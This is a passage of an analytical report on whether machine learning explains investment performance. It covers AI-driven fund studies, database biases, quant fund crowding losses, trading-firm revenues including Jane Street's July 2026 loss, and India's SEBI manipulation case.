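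Of the funds with scores in the top fifth, 46% were still there a year later, compared with about 20% if the rankings had been random.

It is less certain that these funds used machine learning. Some evidence supports the measure, as 46 funds that described themselves as AI funds scored much higher than others with the same style, and fund companies with more AI specialists tended to have higher-scoring funds. But the highest-scoring tenth of funds had a turnover of only 57.5% a year, while a portfolio that followed Gu and colleagues' network could exceed 100% in a month. High scores were also more common among funds that bought cheap or small companies, and a manager could choose many of the same stocks by reading company accounts, without using a model.

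Hu and colleagues repeated the exercise with linear models, and those scores predicted less than half as much extra return. This suggests that the network is better at picking stocks than the linear models, but it doesn't show that the managers used such a network.

### Hedge funds that describe themselves as AI-driven

Chen and colleagues counted a hedge fund as AI-driven only if its description named AI techniques for making forecasts or trading signals. Such funds were about 2.7% of the sample in 2023, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary of the study. Before 2017 they beat other hedge funds by around 6% a year. Hedge funds normally report returns after fees, so this would have been a substantial gain for investors, but the AI group held well under 1% of US hedge fund assets until 2021.

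Early adopters lost their lead too, so weak latecomers cannot be the whole reason for the decline. The funds don't seem to have lost their advantage by copying one another either. The University of Melbourne's *AI-driven investing* reaches this conclusion because the average correlation between two AI-driven funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds in the same strategy category. This finding deserves some caution, because the August 2025 version of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds.

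Competitors outside the group may have caught up. A bank, trading firm or hedge fund can adopt gradient boosting without mentioning it, and such a hedge fund would be in the comparison group. A zero difference after 2017 could therefore mean that machine learning had become too common to give an advantage, rather than that it had stopped working.

The best evidence that AI caused the early gains comes from comparing funds run by the same adviser. AI-driven funds beat the adviser's other funds by about 0.35% a month. Differences between companies' reputations or budgets cannot explain this gap, but differences within a company could, for example if it gave its best researchers to the AI fund.

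A Bridgewater fund that makes decisions primarily with machine learning gained 11% in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The firm's flagship fund gained 34% that year, but it had returned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024.

An older study by Harvey and colleagues, several of whom worked at Man Group, compared computer-driven funds with human-run ones from 1996 to 2014. Among funds that traded shares, both types had an alpha of about 1% a year. Among macro funds, which trade currencies, bonds and other broad markets, the computer-driven ones had an alpha of about 5%, against less than 2% for the human-run ones. Many of these computer-driven macro funds used simple rules to follow price trends, so their success is weak evidence for machine learning. But it suggests a reason to compare AI funds only with others in the same markets, since Chen and colleagues found AI-driven funds concentrated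 in diversified macro strategies.

The study of AI specialists found larger gains when the specialists had a doctorate or had worked in the technology industry. Funds that can attract such people may also have better data and traders, so the 2.64% probably overestimates what the specialists themselves added.

### Hedge funds that trade like ChatGPT

In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng and colleagues had to infer which funds used generative AI, since few disclosed it. Goyal (2025), who discussed the paper at a conference, explains the method. A first regression uses known facts about companies to explain how each fund changed its holdings in a quarter. A second adds scores from ChatGPT. If the scores improve the fit, the fund was probably using ChatGPT or something that produced similar conclusions.

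The researchers then compared how returns changed after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 at funds that adopted it and funds that did not. This comparison removes any constant difference in skill between the two groups, but not the effects of other changes in the same period, such as a new research team. A survey of fund managers supported the measure of AI use.

Hedge funds that adopted generative AI gained 2% to 4% a year, but other investment companies that adopted it gained nothing. In an earlier version of the study, from May 2025, Sheng and colleagues also found no significant benefit for smaller, younger or less active hedge funds. Anyone could subscribe to ChatGPT, so the gain must have come from combining it with something scarcer, which they suggest is AI talent. Whether the gain will last is unknown. Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy of trading on news headlines lost most of its Sharpe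 ratio between 2021 and early 2024.

### Funds that advertise AI

ESMA searched 825,000 documents for mentions of AI or machine learning, then read the results to exclude funds that merely invested in AI companies. That left the 145 funds in the table. AI appeared to be the main basis for decisions in only about 30% of them, and these funds held 5% of the group's €13 billion in assets.

Funds' descriptions of how they use AI can be hard to classify. Slides from AFG (2026), the French asset managers' association, contrast a fund that uses machine learning to help find promising stocks with one whose strategy rests mainly on an AI scoring model. ESMA classed only the second as AI-driven, and the 145 funds it put in that group are 0.3% of its sample. Wong (2025), a study of whether AI-using funds sell together in a crisis, began with a looser definition and found at least one AI-related keyword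 in the prospectuses of 16,529 out of 87,090 share funds, or 19%.

The EU funds that advertised their use of AI did not perform significantly better or worse than other funds. Over the three years to 2024, investors mostly withdrew more money from them than they put in, and their net flows were nearly always worse than those of other EU funds. The number of these funds rose from 57 at the start of 2020 to 115 in mid-2023, then fell to 106 in early 2024. ESMA's sample includes past funds, so most of the other 39 funds in it had presumably closed or merged.

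Some prominent AI hedge funds have also closed. Sentient Investment Management, which evolved its trading strategies by letting large numbers of programs compete, shut down in 2018 after about two years of trading. Its returns were too low to justify the effort, though it had not lost a large amount of money. Hedge funds commonly close for this reason, and such closures attract little attention.

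Exchange-traded funds have a clearer record because their prices are published daily. The best-known AI-run example, the AI Powered Equity ETF, began trading in October 2017 and used IBM's Watson system to help choose US shares. By the end of 2024 it had gained much less than the S&P 500, which investors could have tracked with a cheap index fund. This is only one fund, and its methods have changed since 2017, so its returns don't show what AI can do in general.

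### How fund databases can mislead

Hedge funds report to databases voluntarily, mainly to attract investors. Funds with poor results may choose not to report, and so may funds like Medallion that don't want new money, so the databases omit some of the worst and best funds.

When a fund joins a database, it often supplies its earlier returns too. Suppose a firm starts ten small funds with no skill, an average return of zero and a volatility of 10% a year. After two years it reports only the best one to the database, including its returns from those two years. That fund will typically have earned about 11% a year by luck alone.

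The early lead of AI hedge funds could be exaggerated if many of them joined the database around 2015 and added good past returns, because those returns would fall in the years when the group seemed to do best. Chen and colleagues used year-by-year records of the database, which should reduce the problem if they left out returns from before each fund joined. Hu and colleagues excluded funds with less than $10 million and any returns from before a fund's reported start.

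Deleting closed funds from a database causes a similar error. If a large group of funds has an average alpha of zero and a standard deviation of 10%, and the worst tenth close each year and disappear from the records, the remaining funds will appear to have an average alpha of about 2%. Hu and colleagues avoided this error by using a database that keeps closed funds.

In its 2026 survey, ESMA found that a firm's use of AI was more clearly related to its size than to its line of business. Large firms also tend to have more data and lower trading costs, so comparing the returns of AI users and non-users without accounting for these advantages would overstate the effect of AI.

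Most of these biases make AI funds look better than they are, but vague labels can hide a real benefit. If half the funds labelled AI barely use it, and half the other funds use it without saying so, the two groups will have the same average return however well AI works. Exaggerated claims, like those the SEC found at Delphia and Global Predictions, make the labels even less reliable.

### When similar models lose together

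Funds with similar positions can all lose money at once, even if nothing has changed at the companies they hold. For example, suppose a fund with $100 of capital has bought $300 of shares and sold another $300 short. If a competitor with the same positions suddenly needs cash and closes them, and its trades push the bought shares down by 2% and the shorted ones up by 2%, the first fund loses $12. To restore its ratio of positions to capital, it has to close $72 of positions, which moves prices against the other funds that hold them.

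Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the losses of quantitative funds in August 2007 by simulating a simple strategy that bought stocks that had recently done poorly and sold short those that had done well. Without borrowing, the strategy lost about 7% from August 7 to August 9, then regained about 6% on August 10. They inferred that at least one large fund had rapidly sold a similar portfolio, possibly to cover losses in other markets. A fund that had borrowed heavily and sold on August 9 missed the recovery.

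Chinese quantitative funds suffered a comparable loss in early February 2024. Many held a larger proportion of shares in very small companies than their benchmark indices did, and some had borrowed to buy them. When those shares fell sharply, the funds sold them to reduce risk, which pushed prices lower. Meanwhile, state-backed buying supported the shares of larger companies, which widened the funds' losses relative to the indices. On February 19, the hedge fund Lingjun sold about 2.6 billion yuan of shares within a minute of the market opening, and the exchanges suspended its trading for three days.

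The losses of June and July 2025 happened more slowly. Goldman Sachs estimated that quantitative share funds lost 4.2%, according to MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), while US shares rose by about 8%. Human-run share funds did not have similar losses. MSCI, which sells indices and risk models, found that heavily shorted and volatile stocks did well while profitable companies and recent winners lagged, the opposite of what many quantitative funds bet on.

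MSCI also found that these effects reinforced one another. Suppose heavily shorted stocks and volatile stocks each rise by an extra 1%. A linear risk model would predict an extra 2% for a stock with both traits, but such stocks consistently rose by more than the model implied. This hurt funds that had sold them short. Nearly half of the most heavily shorted fifth of US stocks were also unusually volatile.

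Meanwhile, stocks with extreme values of momentum, profitability and similar traits became less correlated with one another, as one would expect if funds were closing shared positions. MSCI did not have the funds' holdings and offers this only as a plausible explanation. If this is right, the problem was that funds used the same signals, some of which are decades old. In that case, machine learning did not cause the problem, though a model trained on those signals can also have it.

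The low correlations that Chen and colleagues found do not rule out such episodes. The AI-driven funds they studied mostly traded in broad, liquid markets rather than taking long and short positions in individual shares, and a few bad weeks may barely change an average over many years.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Renaissance's funds for outside investors had a worse shock in October 2025, as the earlier table shows. The Institutional Equities fund gained 12.65% the next month, which left it up 2.34% for the year (Taub, 2025, *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*). AQR, which also has long experience of quantitative trading, earned 19.6% in its main multistrategy fund in 2025.

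In October 2026, worries about the value of AI companies contributed to a sell-off in semiconductor shares. Hedgeweek reports that many quantitative funds lost about 1%, less than human-run share and macro funds generally did. Renaissance's Institutional Equities fund gained 6%, and its Institutional Diversified Alpha fund gained 4.6%. Diversified Alpha returned 22.4% over the first ten months of 2026, but it lost more than two-thirds of that amount in October 2025 alone. Its returns vary so much that ten good months are weak evidence of skill.

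## Revenue and profit of proprietary trading firms

Proprietary trading firms have no outside clients, so they do not report returns as hedge funds do. The figure that usually becomes public is net trading revenue, which is gains after direct trading costs, such as exchange fees, but before pay, technology and tax. Jane Street's was nearly four times as high in 2025 as in 2023. But that total includes everything the firm earned, from profits on shares held for a second to a rise in the value of its stake in an AI company, and only some of that could have come from better forecasts.

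### Audited accounts and leaked figures

Virtu, in New York, and Flow Traders, in Amsterdam, are publicly traded, so they must publish audited accounts. XTX Markets is privately owned, but its British companies file public audited accounts. Optiver, a private Amsterdam firm, announces its main annual figures. Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities (a market maker separate from the hedge fund Citadel) keep their accounts private. They give results to their lenders, and journalists get the figures from those documents or from people who have seen them.

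The table gives net trading revenue, or the nearest published equivalent, in billions.

| Firm | Type of figure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | Press reports | – | $10.6 | $20.5 | $39.6 |
| Hudson River Trading | Press reports | – | – | about $8 | $12.3 |
| Citadel Securities | Press reports | $7.5 | $6.3 | $9.7 | $12.2 |
| XTX Markets, three UK companies | Audited | about £2.5 | £2.0 | £2.74 | £3.93 |
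| Optiver | Company announcement | – | – | €3.49 | €4.56 |
| Virtu, including commissions | Audited; 2025 from announced growth | $2.36 | $2.29 | $2.88 | about $3.63 |
| Flow Traders | Audited | €0.46 | €0.30 | €0.47 | – |

The 2025 figures for Jane Street and Hudson River come from Sen's April 2026 report for Reuters, and the last two figures for Citadel Securities come from Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). The XTX totals come from Chmiel's *XTX Markets Posts 50% Profit Jump to £1.28 Billion on Trading Surge* (2025) and *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025* (2026). Virtu's 2025 figure is calculated from the 26% growth reported in Kirui's *Virtu Financial's Trading Income Jumps 34% in 2025 amid Market Volatility* (2026).

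All four firms with figures for both 2022 and 2023 earned less in 2023, when markets were calmer. XTX uses machine learning heavily, but its revenue fell by about 20%, a larger drop than at Citadel Securities or Virtu.

### One losing day in 1,238

In 2014, while preparing to go public, Virtu disclosed that it had lost money on only one of the 1,238 trading days from 2009 to 2013. If daily profits were normally distributed, losing that rarely would require an average daily profit about 3.15 times the standard deviation of daily profit, or an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 50. A trader making the 51% bet from the first section would need about 25,000 independent bets a day to match that ratio.

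Luck cannot explain Virtu's record of almost never having a losing day, which it achieved before deep learning had spread through the industry. But that record left out the cost of staff and computers, and a firm with so few losing days can still have a poor year. Virtu's revenue fell from $3.24 billion in 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, to $2.29 billion in 2023.

### Profit after staff and computers

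Several firms remain profitable after those costs. Optiver made a net profit of €1.77 billion in 2025, or 39% of its trading income. Hudson River kept about 65% of its revenue as profit in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue* reports a profit of $4.2 billion on revenue of $6.4 billion for the first quarter, and its *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* reports $7.4 billion on $11.4 billion for the second. The two firms' percentages may not be comparable, because a private partnership can treat its owners' pay and taxes differently.

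XTX's accounts are audited, but adding its companies' revenues together can count the same money twice. One of the three companies, XTX Markets Technologies, develops intellectual property and charges affiliated trading companies for using it. If a trading company earns £100 and pays £80 to Technologies, adding their revenues gives £180. The two British trading companies had expenses of about £0.88 billion in 2025, so the combined revenue of £3.93 billion could include up to £0.88 billion counted twice. Profits can be added without double counting because the fee is a cost to the company that pays it. As Chmiel reports, the three companies made £1.71 billion after tax, and affiliates abroad may have made additional profit.

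The filings show little about the cost of machine learning. Technologies' administrative expenses doubled to £766 million in 2025, but it spent only £16.3 million on equipment, offices and other long-lived assets, far less than a large GPU cluster costs. Other companies in the group presumably own or rent most of the machines.

### Jane Street's private investments

Jane Street's revenue for the third quarter of 2025 was $6.83 billion, 18% more than a year earlier, according to *Jane Street and Citadel Q3 revenues at record levels* (2025). About $830 million of that, or 12%, came from investments in private companies and funds, mostly the AI company Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). Without the $830 million, revenue would have been about $6 billion, only 4% more than a year earlier. The 4% may understate growth in the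 rest of the business, since the earlier total may also have included some investment gains.

Revenue then more than doubled to $15.5 billion in the fourth quarter. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) again partly attributes the increase to the rising value of private stakes. If those stakes still supplied 12% of revenue, they added $1.9 billion, but a large increase in Anthropic's valuation could have added far more. Choosing Anthropic early took good judgement, but it does not show that a machine-learning model can forecast prices.

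### The loss of July 2026

In July 2026 Jane Street lost about $15 billion, its first monthly loss since 2016. Reuters and Bloomberg at first gave different causes. Reuters attributed all of it to the firm's exposure to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI companies (Sen, 2026, *Exclusive-Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*). Bloomberg reported that losing bets on Asian shares also contributed (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*).

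Hedgeweek's *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures sees Jane Street take $15bn July* summarises a fuller Reuters report that also mentions Asian shares outside the AI sector. eFinancialCareers' *What a Jane Street partner said about losing $15bn in July alone* cites the Wall Street Journal as attributing up to $7 billion of the loss to the fund and the other $8 billion to cutting risk in AI-related shares. The fund therefore probably caused a little under half of the loss.

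According to the Journal, Jane Street had invested $2.5 billion in the fund, and the stake had grown to $10 billion. The July loss returned the stake to roughly its value at the start of the year. The stake therefore added almost nothing to Jane Street's revenue over the seven months, but it raised first-half revenue by up to $7 billion and lowered July revenue by the same amount.

Jane Street usually buys put options, which give it the right to sell at a fixed price, as protection against a crash. It told employees that the puts had helped less than usual because AI shares fell gradually. For example, if a share fell 8% a week for four weeks, it would lose 28% in total, but a series of one-week puts that each pay only if the share drops more than 10% that week would pay nothing.

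The July loss also suggests that second-quarter revenue was about $39 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Revenue for the year was still above $40 billion after the $15 billion loss, so it must have been above $55 billion before, and the first quarter accounted for $16.1 billion of that, according to PPC Land's *Jane Street loses 15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July*. The estimate is too high if the year's total included large gains in early August. Many of the Asian holdings that lost money in July had been among the firm's best trades in the second quarter, so the firm kept part of that quarter's revenue for only a few weeks.

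Turner Batty, a partner, wrote in an internal note that the firm's short-horizon trading "seems more profitable than ever", according to Doherty and colleagues. He mentioned strong market volumes and improvements to the strategies. His remark is plausible, but in the quoted passage he gave no figures and did not mention machine learning, and he was writing to colleagues after a very bad month.

The bond sale that revealed the loss also means Jane Street no longer has to disclose its profits publicly, according to a Financial Times report cited by eFinancialCareers.

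### Busy markets

A market maker's revenue is the value it trades multiplied by what it earns per dollar traded. Volatile markets raise both, because investors trade more and spreads widen. If each rises by 30%, revenue rises by 69% without any improvement in the firm's models.

The next table shows quarterly revenue in billions of dollars. Missing figures are estimated by subtracting the known quarters from the total for a longer period.

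| Firm | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 6.8 | 16.1 | about 39 (estimate) | July alone: −15 |
| Hudson River Trading | 3.7 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 3 to 4 (estimate) |
| Citadel Securities | 2.6 | about 4.5 (estimate) | 7.3 | 3.4 |

The latest figure for Citadel Securities is revenue of more than $15 billion for the first nine months, according to 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026). The estimate for Hudson River uses a nine-month total of just over $21 billion from a Bloomberg report linked in Davies's *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026* (2026).

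Between the second and third quarters of 2026, revenue fell by more than half at Citadel Securities and by about two-thirds at Hudson River. Their models are very unlikely to have worsened that much in three months. The second quarter was exceptional, with a war in Iran and sharp swings in AI shares. Hudson River's third-quarter revenue was close to its level a year earlier, despite its growing investment in AI.

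Davies argues that 2026 brought "the right kind of volatility". Suppose a share repeatedly falls from $20.00 to $19.90 and recovers. A market maker buys from anxious sellers on the way down and sells on the way up, profiting each time. If the share instead falls steadily to $19, the market maker is left with shares it bought at higher prices. Davies adds that quantitative hedge funds had a poor year, although they hire the same kinds of mathematicians and programmers. That suggests a firm's role in the market mattered more in 2026 than how sophisticated its models were.

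Davies does not think volumes were unusually high for the year as a whole, but *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) describes record activity, including the third day on which the New York Stock Exchange processed more than a trillion messages. *US options volumes rise 14% as Nasdaq market share slips in Q3* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that trading in US equity options grew by 14.3% in the third quarter. Revenue at Citadel Securities, which also trades many other products, grew by 29%. If trading in those products grew at a similar rate to options, volume would explain about half of the increase in revenue.

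### Capital, longer positions and retail orders

Proprietary trading and investment, in which firms take positions with their own money, accounted for about six-sevenths of revenue growth at non-bank trading firms in 2025. The research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich estimated that these firms' total revenue rose 45% to $114 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge as Jane Street and Citadel Securities drive record* (2026). Revenue from proprietary trading and investment rose almost 60% to $84.3 billion, while market-making revenue rose 20% to $30.2 billion.

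Banks' trading revenue grew by 13% in the same year, which roughly indicates how much busy markets alone would have added to proprietary firms' revenue, though banks trade under stricter limits on risk. Jane Street's revenue rose by $19 billion, more than half of the industry's increase, so an industry average mostly reflects one unusual firm. Crisil could not determine whether the higher revenue was a lasting change or a peak.

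Part of the growth came from having more money to trade with. If a strategy earns 30% a year and still has spare capacity, doubling its capital doubles its revenue, even if its forecasts are no better. Hudson River had about $20 billion of trading capital at the end of March 2026, and its revenue for that quarter was 32% of that amount. Jane Street also holds some positions for weeks or months, much like a hedge fund. Sen explains that Jane Street has no outside investors who could withdraw their money, so it can wait for a trade to recover.

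A firm's revenue and profit are harder to interpret when it holds positions for longer. A market maker that holds a share for two seconds gains almost nothing from a general rise in prices, but a portfolio it holds for three months can make billions of dollars simply because share prices rose. Judging skill then requires knowing the firm's alpha (its return beyond what market movements explain), which trading firms do not publish.

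Citadel Securities has another advantage because it handles more than a third of US retail investors' share trades. Brokers send it these orders directly, often in return for payment. The firm faces less adverse selection on them, meaning it loses less to better-informed traders. For example, if it earns 0.5 cents per share from the spread and loses 0.4 cents to such traders on an exchange, it keeps 0.1 cents. If it loses only 0.1 cents on retail orders, it keeps 0.4 cents before paying the broker. A forecasting model can help the firm set its prices for these orders, but a competitor with the same model and no agreements with brokers would not receive them.

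### The dispute in India

A trading firm can also profit by moving a price instead of predicting it, and India's securities regulator accused Jane Street of doing this. On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) temporarily barred the firm from trading and ordered it to hand over about $570 million in alleged unlawful gains. SEBI alleged that Jane Street pushed up the Bank Nifty index, which tracks Indian banks, by buying large quantities of the shares in it. It said the firm also held much larger options positions that would profit when the index fell back. For example, a $5 million loss on the shares would be worthwhile if the options gained $50 million.

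Jane Street denied manipulation and described the trades as ordinary index arbitrage. It said options had become expensive relative to the shares, so it bought the shares and sold the same exposure through options. The firm was likely to argue that heavy retail demand had created the opportunity, according to Reuters' *Jane Street likely to argue retail demand drove its India trades* (2025). Buying shares while betting on a fall through options is consistent with either manipulation or arbitrage, so much depends on whether the size and timing of the trades made sense as arbitrage. Jane Street appealed, claiming that SEBI had withheld important documents, and a tribunal asked the regulator to respond to that claim, Disruption Banking reported.

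Jane Street's total revenue nearly doubled in 2025, but India cannot account for that growth. According to Bloomberg's *Jane Street's India Revenue Shrank Before SEBI Trading Ban* (2025), India supplied $2.3 billion of the firm's revenue in 2024, more than a tenth of the total, but only about $500 million, or 3%, in the first half of 2025.

### Whether heavy users of machine learning grew faster

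If machine learning were the main cause of growth, the firms that use it most should have grown faster than the others. XTX, Hudson River and Jane Street are among the heaviest users, judging by their GPU clusters and public statements. Hudson River's head of AI, Iain Dunning, expects the firm's computing capacity to increase dramatically in 2027, according to Hedgeweek.

| Firm | Revenue growth in 2025 | Growth from 2022 to 2025 |
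|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 93% | – |
| Hudson River Trading | about 54% | – |
| XTX Markets | 43% | about 57% |
| Optiver | 30% | – |
| Virtu | 26% | about 54% |
| Citadel Securities | 25% | about 63% |

All three grew faster than the other firms in 2025. But over the three years from 2022, XTX grew about as much as Virtu and slightly less than Citadel Securities. Converting its revenue from pounds to dollars would put XTX slightly ahead of both, so the comparison depends on the starting year and the currency. Hudson River pulled further ahead in 2026. Its revenue in nine months was over 70% higher than in all of 2025, while Citadel Securities' was about 23% higher.

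None of the firms in the table is known to trade without machine learning. Optiver lists AI among its main investments, and the AFM found machine-learning components in nearly every share and futures algorithm at four Dutch firms. The table therefore compares firms that appear to use a lot of machine learning with firms that may use somewhat less, or may only talk about it less. The firms also trade different products, so a burst of options trading helps Optiver more than a firm that concentrates on currencies.

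Even if we knew exactly how much each firm used machine learning, we couldn't separate its effect on revenue from the effects of other changes. Hudson River added capital, longer holding periods and AI models in the same years. Suppose a firm doubles its capital and a better model raises its profit per dollar of capital by 20%. Revenue rises by 140%. The model alone would have raised revenue by 20%, but removing it after the capital has doubled would reduce revenue by 40% of the original amount. The model's full contribution is larger still if it also made longer holding periods possible or enabled the firm to borrow the extra capital.

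Causation may also run in the other direction, with profits paying for computers. XTX announced its €1 billion data-centre project in January 2025, just after a year in which its profit rose by more than 50%. A firm that made large profits from speed or busy markets could buy the same machines and would then appear in the table as a fast-growing user of machine learning.
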